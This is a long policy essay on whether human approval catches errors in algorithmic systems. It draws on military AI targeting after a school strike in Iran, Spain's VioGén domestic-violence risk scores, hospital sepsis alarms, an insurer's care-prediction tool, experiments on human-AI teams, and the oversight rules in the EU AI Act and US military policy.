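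The evidence does not prove that AI makes each strike more dangerous. Software could plausibly have saved the children in Minab by comparing the database with a public map. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has begun using AI to verify intelligence since the attack. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and a tool that only copies existing work will repeat those assumptions faster.

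To measure the effects of AI-assisted targeting, researchers would need a record of every proposed target, including those reviewers rejected. For each target, the record would have to show whether software or an analyst proposed it, how old the intelligence was, how long each person spent on it, and what an investigation later found on the ground. Researchers could then compare similar targets proposed by software and by analysts, and see whether longer reviews led to fewer mistakes. An army could also put a few known errors through the system, such as a hospital labelled as a military site, and count how many its reviewers caught.

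If 2% of strikes hit civilians by mistake and AI reduced this to 1%, researchers would need to compare about 2,300 strikes with the software and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. There are too few strikes in Somalia for this, but the Iran campaign passed that number within days. The Pentagon's systems probably hold much of the information about how those targets were chosen. It is harder to learn what happened to the people at the strike sites, because somebody has to investigate afterwards. By early July, according to Cohen's sources, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, even for Minab. An American official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

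## What has happened when police, hospitals and insurers relied on risk scores?

Police forces, hospitals and health insurers can learn from their mistakes more easily than an air force can, because they know who they scored and often find out what happened to them. VioGén, the Spanish police software, has the longest record. Much evidence also exists on the alarms that warn American hospitals of sepsis, and court records are growing on nH Predict, which estimates how long an elderly patient needs nursing care.

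### How VioGén produces a rating

In most of Spain, when a woman reports a violent partner, a police officer fills in VioGén's form. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the rulebook for the current version, bars the woman from filling it in herself. The officer should compare her account with information from witnesses, relatives, documents and the man himself, then mark each warning sign as present, absent or unknown. Some signs, such as jealousy or suicidal behaviour in the man, count for more than others, but the ministry keeps the exact weights secret.

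The software assigns a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme. Each level comes with measures that the police must carry out and a deadline for reassessing the woman, from 72 hours at the extreme level to 60 or 90 days at the low one. Officers may raise the level if they have noticed something that the form does not cover, but they may not lower it.

Officers accept 95% of ratings and therefore raise about one in twenty. By January 2025 the police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments. If the rate held throughout, officers overruled the software about 350,000 times. The ministry has not released the data that would show whether the women in those cases were in more danger than their scores suggested.

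### Women with low ratings

The Star reports that judicial reviews included VioGén's risk ratings for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them as at negligible or low risk.

VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after she told police near Seville in 2016 that her husband had punched and choked her. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children. Her family won a case against the state in 2020.

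A police risk score can influence the judge who is supposed to provide a second check on the police. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a judge who refused to stop a father from seeing his two daughters, partly because the police had estimated the risk as low. Seven months later, the father killed them both. A low rating can also discourage people from asking for help. When Lobna Hemid's husband ignored his restraining order, her brother-in-law appealed to her public lawyer. He remembers the lawyer answering that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

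Of the murdered women, 56% had a low or negligible rating, the two lowest levels, compared with 83% of all women with active cases in 2024. If the ratings were unrelated to the risk of being killed, the two shares should be about the same. On these figures, women rated medium or above were killed at almost four times the rate of women rated lower. The comparison is rough because the deaths come from earlier years than the active cases, but it suggests that the ratings contain some information about who is in mortal danger, though far too little to treat a low rating as reassurance.

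Earlier versions may have performed worse. Of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had been rated at negligible or low risk, according to a report listed in the AI Incident Database. That is no better than chance, although 15 deaths are too few to support a firm conclusion. The ministry has since changed the form and added a separate scale for homicide risk.

### Why the deaths do not give an error rate

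The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. Both points are fair, but nobody can calculate VioGén's error rate from a list of murders, for more basic reasons.

Killings are very rare, even among women who have reported violence. By the ministry's count, 247 of about 814,000 women were killed after an assessment, or 0.03%. At that rate, even if a tool had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, much better than anything the police have, only about one in 370 of its alarms would be right. Past violence is too common to help much as a warning sign. *Against All Odds, Femicide Did Not Increase During the First Year* points out that Spanish police identified 59,000 suspected domestic attackers in 2019, about as many people as the country's prisons held.

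Researchers can study repeat attacks instead, which are much more common. But police protection distorts these figures and can even make a good tool look worse than useless. The numbers below are invented.

| | 1,000 women rated high | 1,000 women rated low |
|---|---|---|
| Would suffer another attack without the police | 400 | 150 |
| Attacks that the police prevent | 300 | 10 |
| Attacks that appear in the records | 100 | 140 |

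The tool in this example correctly identified which women were in more danger, but the records show more attacks on the women it rated low. In actual cases, 14% of women rated low and 8% of those rated negligible have reported further harm.

Those percentages also depend on women going back to the police, because a woman who stops reporting looks safe in the data. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues raise this possibility in a poster about women born abroad, who seem to suffer fewer repeat attacks than women born in Spain but are heavily over-represented among those killed after making a report. If foreign-born women are more reluctant to return to the police, a model fitted to police records will underestimate how much protection they need.

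The most important missing information is how well officers would judge risk without the software. The ministry says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Better scoring may explain part of the fall, but the police introduced mandatory protection at the same time as the scores, and courts and public attitudes changed too. *Identifying Risk Patterns in Brazilian Police Reports Preceding Femicides* (2024) cites a comparison in which a simple machine-learning method did slightly better than VioGén at picking out high-risk cases. Both did badly: the machine-learning method scored 14% and VioGén 10% on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The comparison did not test officers' unaided judgement.

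The researcher Ujué Agudo suggests that people state their own decision before they see the machine's. She wants to keep officers thinking, but this would also provide the missing comparison between officers' decisions and the software's, with almost no extra work. After a year, the ministry would have tens of thousands of cases in which the officer and the software disagreed.

Outsiders have had much less to work with. The BBC reports that in 2018 the ministry did not take up an offer from Eticas, which audits algorithms, to examine VioGén confidentially and for free. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that most of the published research is fairly positive, but that critics object that it comes from people who work on the tool with the government.

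*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), by ten lawyers, statisticians and mathematicians in Valencia, contains the most thorough independent assessment of VioGén. The team considers the ministry's claim to have reduced repeat violence consistent with the available data. It finds VioGén good at identifying women at low risk, most of whom suffer no further attack, but weaker at the top of the scale, where many women rated high or extreme risk suffer none either. Protection probably explains part of this, and the designers also accepted many false alarms to miss fewer women in danger. The team defends that choice for police patrols, which hardly restrict the accused man's rights, but would object if judges began to restrict him automatically based on the same score.

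### The 2025 revision

The Valencia team finished most of its work in 2022, so its findings concern the old system. The rules that took effect on 30 June 2025 no longer include a "negligible" level, so under them Escarraman would start at "low" at least. When certain warning signs occur together, the new software also attaches a notice to the police file telling the judge that the case may be lethal and recommending an expert forensic assessment.

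Having experts assess victims is a sensible response to judges relying on low risk scores, if experts are available. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reports that the units that assess victims are overloaded or do not exist yet. The prosecutor she interviewed nonetheless considers the new VioGén a good tool.

No independent evaluation of the new version seems to have appeared. Elia (2026) reports in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* that the number of active cases grew from 92,000 in mid-2024 to 106,992 in November 2026, and that eight murdered women had restraining orders when they died. A better score alone would probably not have saved them, because a court had already recognised the danger.

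### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis warning systems have the opposite problem, since staff ignore most of their warnings. The best-known example is the first sepsis model from Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with their electronic records. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes from a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medical history and doctors' orders, and warned staff when the score passed a threshold that each hospital chose. Doctors and nurses were free to ignore the warning.

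Hundreds of hospitals had Epic's sepsis model before anyone outside the company published a large test of it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alarms were correct. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. Epic replied that the study left out the tuning hospitals do before they switch the model on.

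Tuning could change the number of alarms, but the model would still have learned partly from what doctors were already doing. An order for antibiotics raised the score, so some alarms went off for patients whom doctors were already treating. When a later Michigan study (2024) counted only the scores from before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, the 63% fell to 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss.

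An alarm is useful mainly when it identifies a patient whom the staff have missed. In the 2021 study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alarms. If examining a patient takes ten minutes, finding each of them would take more than six hours of staff time. That might be justified to save a life, but the nurse who answers the alarms makes 37 wasted visits for each useful one, and she has other patients. It is reasonable for her to learn to respond slowly to such a system, but she may then also be slow to reach a patient who needs antibiotics.

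Conditions can also change faster than hospitals adjust their thresholds. When Covid-19 reached 24 American hospitals in 2020, the daily number of sepsis alarms rose by 43% even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. The model scored Covid-19 as if it were sepsis, and Michigan's hospital turned its alarms off.

Yet the same Epic model generated the alert that got antibiotics to emergency patients sooner in the randomised trial. Emergency staff know little about each patient at first, so even a rough warning can add useful information. A weak prediction can therefore help if it reaches the right person early enough, and the Michigan results do not show that every hospital should have stopped using the model.

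Epic released a revised version in 2022 that relies less on doctors' orders, and it advises hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Other developers have tried to send fewer and better alarms. COMPOSER, built at the University of California San Diego, gives no prediction when a patient is too unlike those in its training data. After two emergency departments introduced it, the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points. TREWS, from Johns Hopkins University, prompts the doctor to confirm or dismiss each alarm. Doctors responded to 89% of the alarms and confirmed 38% of those. The death rate was about 3 percentage points lower among patients whose doctors confirmed the alarm within three hours than among those whose doctors took longer.

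Neither study was randomised. In the second, a doctor may have confirmed an alarm quickly because the ward was calm or the signs were obvious, and either could improve a patient's chances. But a response rate of 89% shows that alarm fatigue is not inevitable.

### nH Predict

Under Medicare Advantage, American insurers manage publicly funded health cover for older people. After a fall or a stroke, a patient may need weeks in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, and the insurer decides how much of the stay to pay for. A tool called nH Predict estimates how many days the patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, describes how the tool became the subject of a lawsuit in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

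Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for almost a year of further care until he died, and his estate sued in November 2023. The complaint alleges that the company let the software override doctors' judgement. It alleges that the company did so knowing that only about 0.2% of patients appealed refusals and that about 90% of the refusals they appealed were overturned.

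UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide to help families and care providers plan, and that it does not make coverage decisions. The company says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each patient's plan.

The 90% refers only to refusals that patients appealed, so newspapers and social media are wrong to call it an "error rate". Out of 100,000 refusals, an appeal rate of 0.2% gives 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the other 99,800 refusals may include a much smaller share of mistakes. The figures are compatible with very few of the refusals being wrong, or almost all of them. They show that the company received very little information about its errors, and that it saved money whenever a patient with a good case gave up. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of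 3.2 million refusals and won more than 80% of the time. The insurer or an outside reviewer therefore later judged nearly one refusal in ten to be wrong, though most of these had nothing to do with nH Predict.

According to internal documents that Potter cites, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the software, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days. Employees who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to a case manager's whole workload of 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, the predictions would total 1,000 days and she would have a margin of ten. If one stroke patient needed ten extra days, she would have to refuse extra days to everyone else or send someone home early to meet the target.

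Even an accurate prediction of this kind is also a poor measure of need. It estimates how long similar patients stayed, and some of them presumably left because an insurer had stopped paying. If it gives the median, half of those patients stayed longer. Doctors can use such a number to plan, but under a 1% target, ordinary differences between patients count as mistakes by the staff.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue, because the company had promised in its insurance documents that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm. By late September no court had ruled on whether the allegations were true.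 Humana faces a similar suit over the same software, and Cigna faces one over a different system, which its doctors allegedly used to refuse claims in batches at about one a second. The UnitedHealth case may depend on whether an employee who can be punished for departing from a prediction is still making the decision.

### The price of overruling a score

How often people overrule a score depends on how easy or risky it is for them to do so, as well as on how good the score is. Doctors could dismiss a TREWS sepsis alarm with a click, and they dismissed most of them. An employee could allegedly lose her job for departing from nH Predict.

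Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* that an official who contradicts the VioGén software has to justify it in writing and will bear the blame alone if things go badly, while one who follows it can blame the protocol for a disaster. The argument is convincing for decisions to lower a risk rating, but Spanish officers can only raise one. If they raise it unnecessarily, the police guard a woman who was not in danger, and nobody is likely to discover the mistake. Fear of blame should therefore lead officers to raise ratings often.

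Workload better explains why officers don't raise the risk ratings. Every measure attached to a higher level is compulsory, and the officer's own unit usually has to carry it out. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. If the measures exceed what the unit can do, the rules require the officer to tell superiors and record the shortfall in VioGén. An officer can accept the score without doing anything wrong, whereas raising ten ratings would either give colleagues who are already behind another week of patrols or create a written record that the police failed to provide them.

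### How many deaths a threshold accepts

The same shortage of staff affects the thresholds. A police force that can closely watch only one woman in six has to classify the other five as safe enough, however much danger they are in. Spain has not made public how it chose its thresholds, but we can estimate what they imply. If 0.03% of women in the system are killed, and the lowest ratings cover 83% of the women and 56% of the deaths, then about one in 5,000 women with those ratings is killed.

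Leaving women rated "low" risk without a constant guard may be the best the police can do with the people they have. Guarding 5,000 women around the clock to save one of them would take more officers than most Spanish cities employ, and those officers would save more lives elsewhere. But it is a decision about how much protection a life is worth, and a woman told that her risk is "low" isn't told about that decision. A hospital makes a similar choice when it raises the threshold for sepsis alarms because its nurses are exhausted, and an insurer makes one when it decides how many days a case manager may add.

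Martínez Garay's team argues that such choices are political and that citizens have a right to know about them. Secrecy might be justified if publishing the thresholds helped violent men avoid detection, but a man cannot easily change what his partner tells the police. The team points to Catalonia, whose government publishes anonymised data from RisCanvi, its tool for scoring prisoners, so any researcher can check how well it works.

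## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

When a score or recommendation is wrong, the organisation that relied on it can usually say that a person made the final decision. That is reassuring only if the person had a good chance of noticing the mistake. Simple arithmetic shows how good that chance has to be.

### When a reviewer improves on the machine

Imagine software that gives yes-or-no advice, such as whether a patient has sepsis, and a doctor who may accept or reject it. The advice is right with probability a. The doctor wrongly rejects good advice with probability r and catches bad advice with probability d. Since there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one, so the share of cases they get right together is:

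joint accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)d

Suppose software gives a doctor the right advice 90% of the time, and she rejects 5% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. In 1,000 cases, she replaces 45 of the software's 900 right answers with wrong ones and corrects 30 of its 100 wrong ones. The final decision is then right in 885 cases, or 88.5%, compared with 90% if the software's advice had been followed every time.

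The doctor improves accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, so (1 − a)d must be greater than ar. Dividing both sides by r(1 − a) gives the condition:

d/r > a/(1 − a)

The doctor's review reduces errors only if more than half of the advice she rejects is wrong. Here, only 30 of the 75 recommendations she rejects are wrong. When the software is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject bad advice as good advice, and she is only six times as likely. The condition gets harder to meet as the software gets more accurate.

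| Accuracy of the advice | d/r must exceed | Joint accuracy if r = 5% and d = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 80% | 4 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.4% |

The model treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If they differ, the condition becomes:

d/r > a/(1 − a) × (cost of rejecting good advice ÷ cost of accepting bad advice)

Suppose the 1,000 pieces of advice are all recommendations to strike a building. The reviewer rejects 45 lawful targets and saves 30 civilian buildings. Her review does more good than harm if mistakenly hitting a civilian building is more than one and a half times as bad as passing over a lawful target, and most people would put the ratio far higher. With a sepsis alarm, rejecting correct advice is the worse error, because it may kill the patient, while answering a false alarm takes ten minutes.

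The model also holds d fixed while a rises, although people watch a system less closely as it improves. It assumes that rejecting a wrong answer supplies the right one, which is not true when a diagnosis has twenty possible answers. It leaves out what else the reviewer could have done with her time.

### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the arrangements, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23.

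The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, since the better performer in an experiment may owe part of its lead to luck. But luck can't explain the difference Vaccaro and colleagues found when they divided the experiments by who was better alone. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

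One set of experiments shows the difference clearly, because the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73% were the same in each task. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human approval works worst where the AI is better at the task than people are, which is also where organisations have the most reason to buy it.

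*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the earlier analysis to cover generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 means that a randomly chosen score from the combination beats one from the better performer about 40% of the time.

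The new figure is lower than the old one, but their margins of error overlap, so the drop is not good evidence that people have become worse at working with AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process. The update also combines accuracy with speed and creative quality, and it leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it provides little evidence about a scored questionnaire like the Basque one.

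These averages do not justify removing the reviewer in armies or hospitals. In most experiments, a rare disaster counts as one error among many, and no army has published how accurate its targeting software is without people. In the Pentagon's older figures, human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven did. When reviewers are more accurate than the machine and have time to look, they usually improve on its results.

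### Green's objection

Lawmakers began to require human oversight before much of this evidence existed. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies requires. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, then ask the same officials to check the predictions, which is harder than making their own.

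Green's second argument is that the rules do harm even when people follow them properly, because they make it acceptable to use tools that an agency could not otherwise defend. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because it found that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has a purpose only if it can change sentences, which raises the same worries about accuracy and fairness that the court had set aside.

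Green also objects that oversight rules move the blame from the people who chose the system to the official who used it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although by his own account the software was wrong 96% of the time.

He proposes requiring an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The justification would be public, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

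Green's claim about what people can do is too strong. The people who identified birds were good overseers, and he himself calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight. Much of his evidence also concerns accuracy, but an official who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still prevent the errors that matter most. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other reasons for involving a person, such as slowing a process down, keeping it going when the software fails, or treating the person affected with dignity. A woman who reports a violent husband may reasonably want an officer to listen to her even if he does not improve the score.

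Approval in advance also has limits. A public hearing about Maven could have considered its error rates, but it would not have discovered that one building in Minab had become a school, so somebody still has to look at individual cases. And armies would keep much of the justification secret.

His argument about the burden of proof holds despite these objections. Agencies adopt oversight because they have a plausible theory of why it should work, but a hospital would not buy a drug on that basis. Agencies could measure r and d in a trial before relying on either.

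### Eight ways to improve the check

Researchers and officials have proposed many remedies. Some help a reviewer catch more of the machine's errors, while others only make her agree with it more often, and joint accuracy can rise either way. The table continues the example of 1,000 cases in which the machine is right 900 times.

| Arrangement | Right decisions | Machine errors corrected, out of 100 |
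|---|---|---|
| Always follow the machine | 900 | 0 |
| One reviewer (r = 5%, d = 30%) | 885 | 30 |
| One reviewer who agrees more readily (r = 1%, d = 15%) | 906 | 15 |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can reject | 863 | 51 |
| Two independent reviewers, who must both reject | 907 | 9 |
| One reviewer who decides only 200 doubtful cases | 930 | 56 |

Reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the machine's cannot anchor on it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that this and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants liked the most effective designs least. But people may also become attached to their first answer. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022, those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether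 it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Answering first is therefore more attractive when bad advice is common or very harmful. It also creates a record of unaided decisions, which the Spanish police lack.

**Showing uncertainty.** A system can display how confident it is, so that people know when to be careful. The 2024 meta-analysis found that this had no significant effect. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy reported in 2020 that confidence scores helped people trust the AI more when it was more reliable, but did not make their decisions more accurate. A low score helps a person correct the machine only if they have information that the machine lacks. The score also doesn't warn of errors that the system cannot detect, such as a wrong "military" label in an official database.

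Explanations also made no significant difference in 2024. In the 2026 update, they were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the researchers report no such link for the comparison with the better performer. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. The third row of the table shows how both findings could be true. If a persuasive explanation makes the reviewer reject good advice less often, she gets 906 cases right instead of 885, but catches only half as many of the machine's mistakes. A hospital might accept that trade-off for minor decisions, but it makes a reviewer worse at her job if that job is to stop strikes on schools.

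Airport screeners search for weapons that almost never appear, and people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airports therefore insert false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. Planted errors seem to help with automation too. Elin Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that people who had experienced a few failures in training checked the system more thoroughly, though not thoroughly enough to remove the problem.

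Planted errors also make it possible to measure d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, d is probably between 21% and 39%. An army would have to make sure that planted targets could never reach a missile crew, and that reviewers could not recognise them by their format.

**Referring only doubtful cases.** The last row of the table assumes that the machine marks 200 cases as doubtful and is right in 65% of them, while a reviewer with more time for each is right in 80%. She reviews only a fifth of the cases, and the total of 930 right decisions is the best in the table. The evidence for this approach is promising but thin. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better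 results on both measures, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such associations do not establish causes. In a 2023 study of British breast-screening records, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues used software to decide when to rely on its own judgement and when to rely on the radiologists'. They estimated that this would cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers.

In this arrangement nobody reviews the other 800 cases, which include 30 of the machine's errors. The old label on the Minab school would probably have been among these unreviewed errors, since nothing in the official record gave reason for doubt. An organisation that refers only doubtful cases to people should also have them check a random sample of the confident ones.

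Two reviewers who each catch 30% of the system's errors will together catch 51% if their mistakes are independent. They will also reject almost twice as much good advice if either can say no. That may be acceptable for a strike, since a lawful target can often wait. But colleagues who see the same screen do not make independent mistakes. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulator made about as many automation errors as people working alone. A second reviewer adds more if she works separately, has other sources, and doesn't know what the first one decided.

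**Minimum review time.** There is some evidence that delay encourages thought, since Buçinca and her colleagues tested a version in which people had to wait for the AI's suggestion. There seems to be no good evidence on how many minutes a target or a patient needs. A minimum would still limit the pace. If 20 reviewers work 12-hour days and spend at least half an hour on each target, they can approve no more than 480 a day. Steven Feldstein, the former American official, told O'Connor that operators now have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence, and that mistakes will follow. But extra time is useful only if the reviewer can look something up or call someone, since looking longer at an out-of-date label does little to reveal the mistake.

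All the other remedies depend on auditing outcomes to learn who was right. Breast-screening programmes do this by counting the cancers that appear between screenings. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that it matters less whether a person or a machine decides.

Armies often lack the records for such an audit. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, an official boasted that AI had helped to find the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether it had, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. In Iran, the difficulty is instead a shortage of strikes without Maven for comparison, because the system supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in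 Foreign Policy In Focus. The commentary also notes that no rule obliges the Pentagon to pause, order an independent audit and report publicly after grave harm to civilians.

### What makes control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through debates on autonomous weapons after the British charity Article 36 began to promote it in 2013. Governments with very different aims could support it, partly because it had no agreed definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in 2018. Their definition requires that a system respond to the reasons that ought to guide the decision, and that at least one person involved in designing or using it understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

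In a more practical account from 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on her judgement, and the intention to do the job properly. An overseer can have some of these and lack others. Officers in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on a name had the formal power to reject it but almost no time to find a reason. An analyst who saw a photograph of the Minab building with a military label lacked the facts. UnitedHealth's case managers may have had time and facts, but allegedly risked discipline if they departed from the prediction.

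An inspector would learn little from a log showing that someone clicked "approve". She would need to know how long the person took, what information they had that the machine lacked, how often they refused, and what happened to them when they did. She would also need to know whether a refusal stopped the action or only delayed it, because another officer could approve the same target ten minutes later.

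### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also says they should be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

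High-risk uses include emergency triage and software police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén is therefore probably high-risk, if its scored questionnaire counts as AI under the Act. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police.

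Article 14 is better than requiring only human approval, since it covers the design of the system as well as the person using it. But awareness of automation bias is a weak protection. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on judging a language model's answers, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and a company could satisfy much of it with a clear screen, a manual and a stop button.

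These duties do not apply yet. They were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them for many high-risk uses, including law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to triage and police systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

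Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European hospital that buys triage software will have to assign trained overseers, but the Act will not require this of an army that buys targeting software. The usual justification is that member states remain responsible for national security and that the law of war already applies to their armies. The law of war requires commanders to verify targets but does not specify how they should check a machine's recommendation.

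### The gap in military rules

American policy has a similar gap. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not cover software like Maven that only recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software. They propose that one named person in the chain of command be accountable for each strike involving AI-generated targets, and that operators carefully review each target at every stage. The software would have to keep a readable record of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as they review weapons.

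Naming an officer and keeping a record would make later investigations much easier. The duty to review carefully is open to Green's objection, because a commander can order careful review without allowing enough time for it. A written chain of reasoning may also persuade a reviewer even if it doesn't describe what determined the output. The proposal would be stronger if it required the Pentagon to test how many planted errors reviewers catch at the pace of a real campaign.

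Congress has started to look at the problem. Its defence act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. However, their testimony is not binding, and testing the model alone would not show what happens when a tired officer uses it.

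The UN's main talks have focused on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts, meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had until 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument. Its draft text describes weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A system whose recommendations a person approves in 20 seconds falls outside that description, even if the person contributes very little. The General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly in a December 2024 resolution, but such resolutions are not binding.

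Governments at war also have their own reasons for what they say on the subject. At a Security Council meeting on 24 November 2026, Iran's ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, said that rapid technological change raises the risk of miscalculation and civilian casualties. The warning is sensible, but he used it to support Iran's case against the United States and Israel, and it contains no standard for how an army should check a target.

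### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command has changed how it checks targets without waiting for new law. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the school strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian life near targets and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

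The new flags could correct a weakness in the earlier routine. According to Albergotti, people normally reviewed targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if they noticed something odd. The comparison therefore depended on someone already being suspicious. Software that compares the images for every target can flag problems that no one has noticed.

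These checks came after the Pentagon had ended its programme for reducing civilian harm. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced that harm over the past year. The administration also now allows less senior officers than before to approve some lethal strikes.

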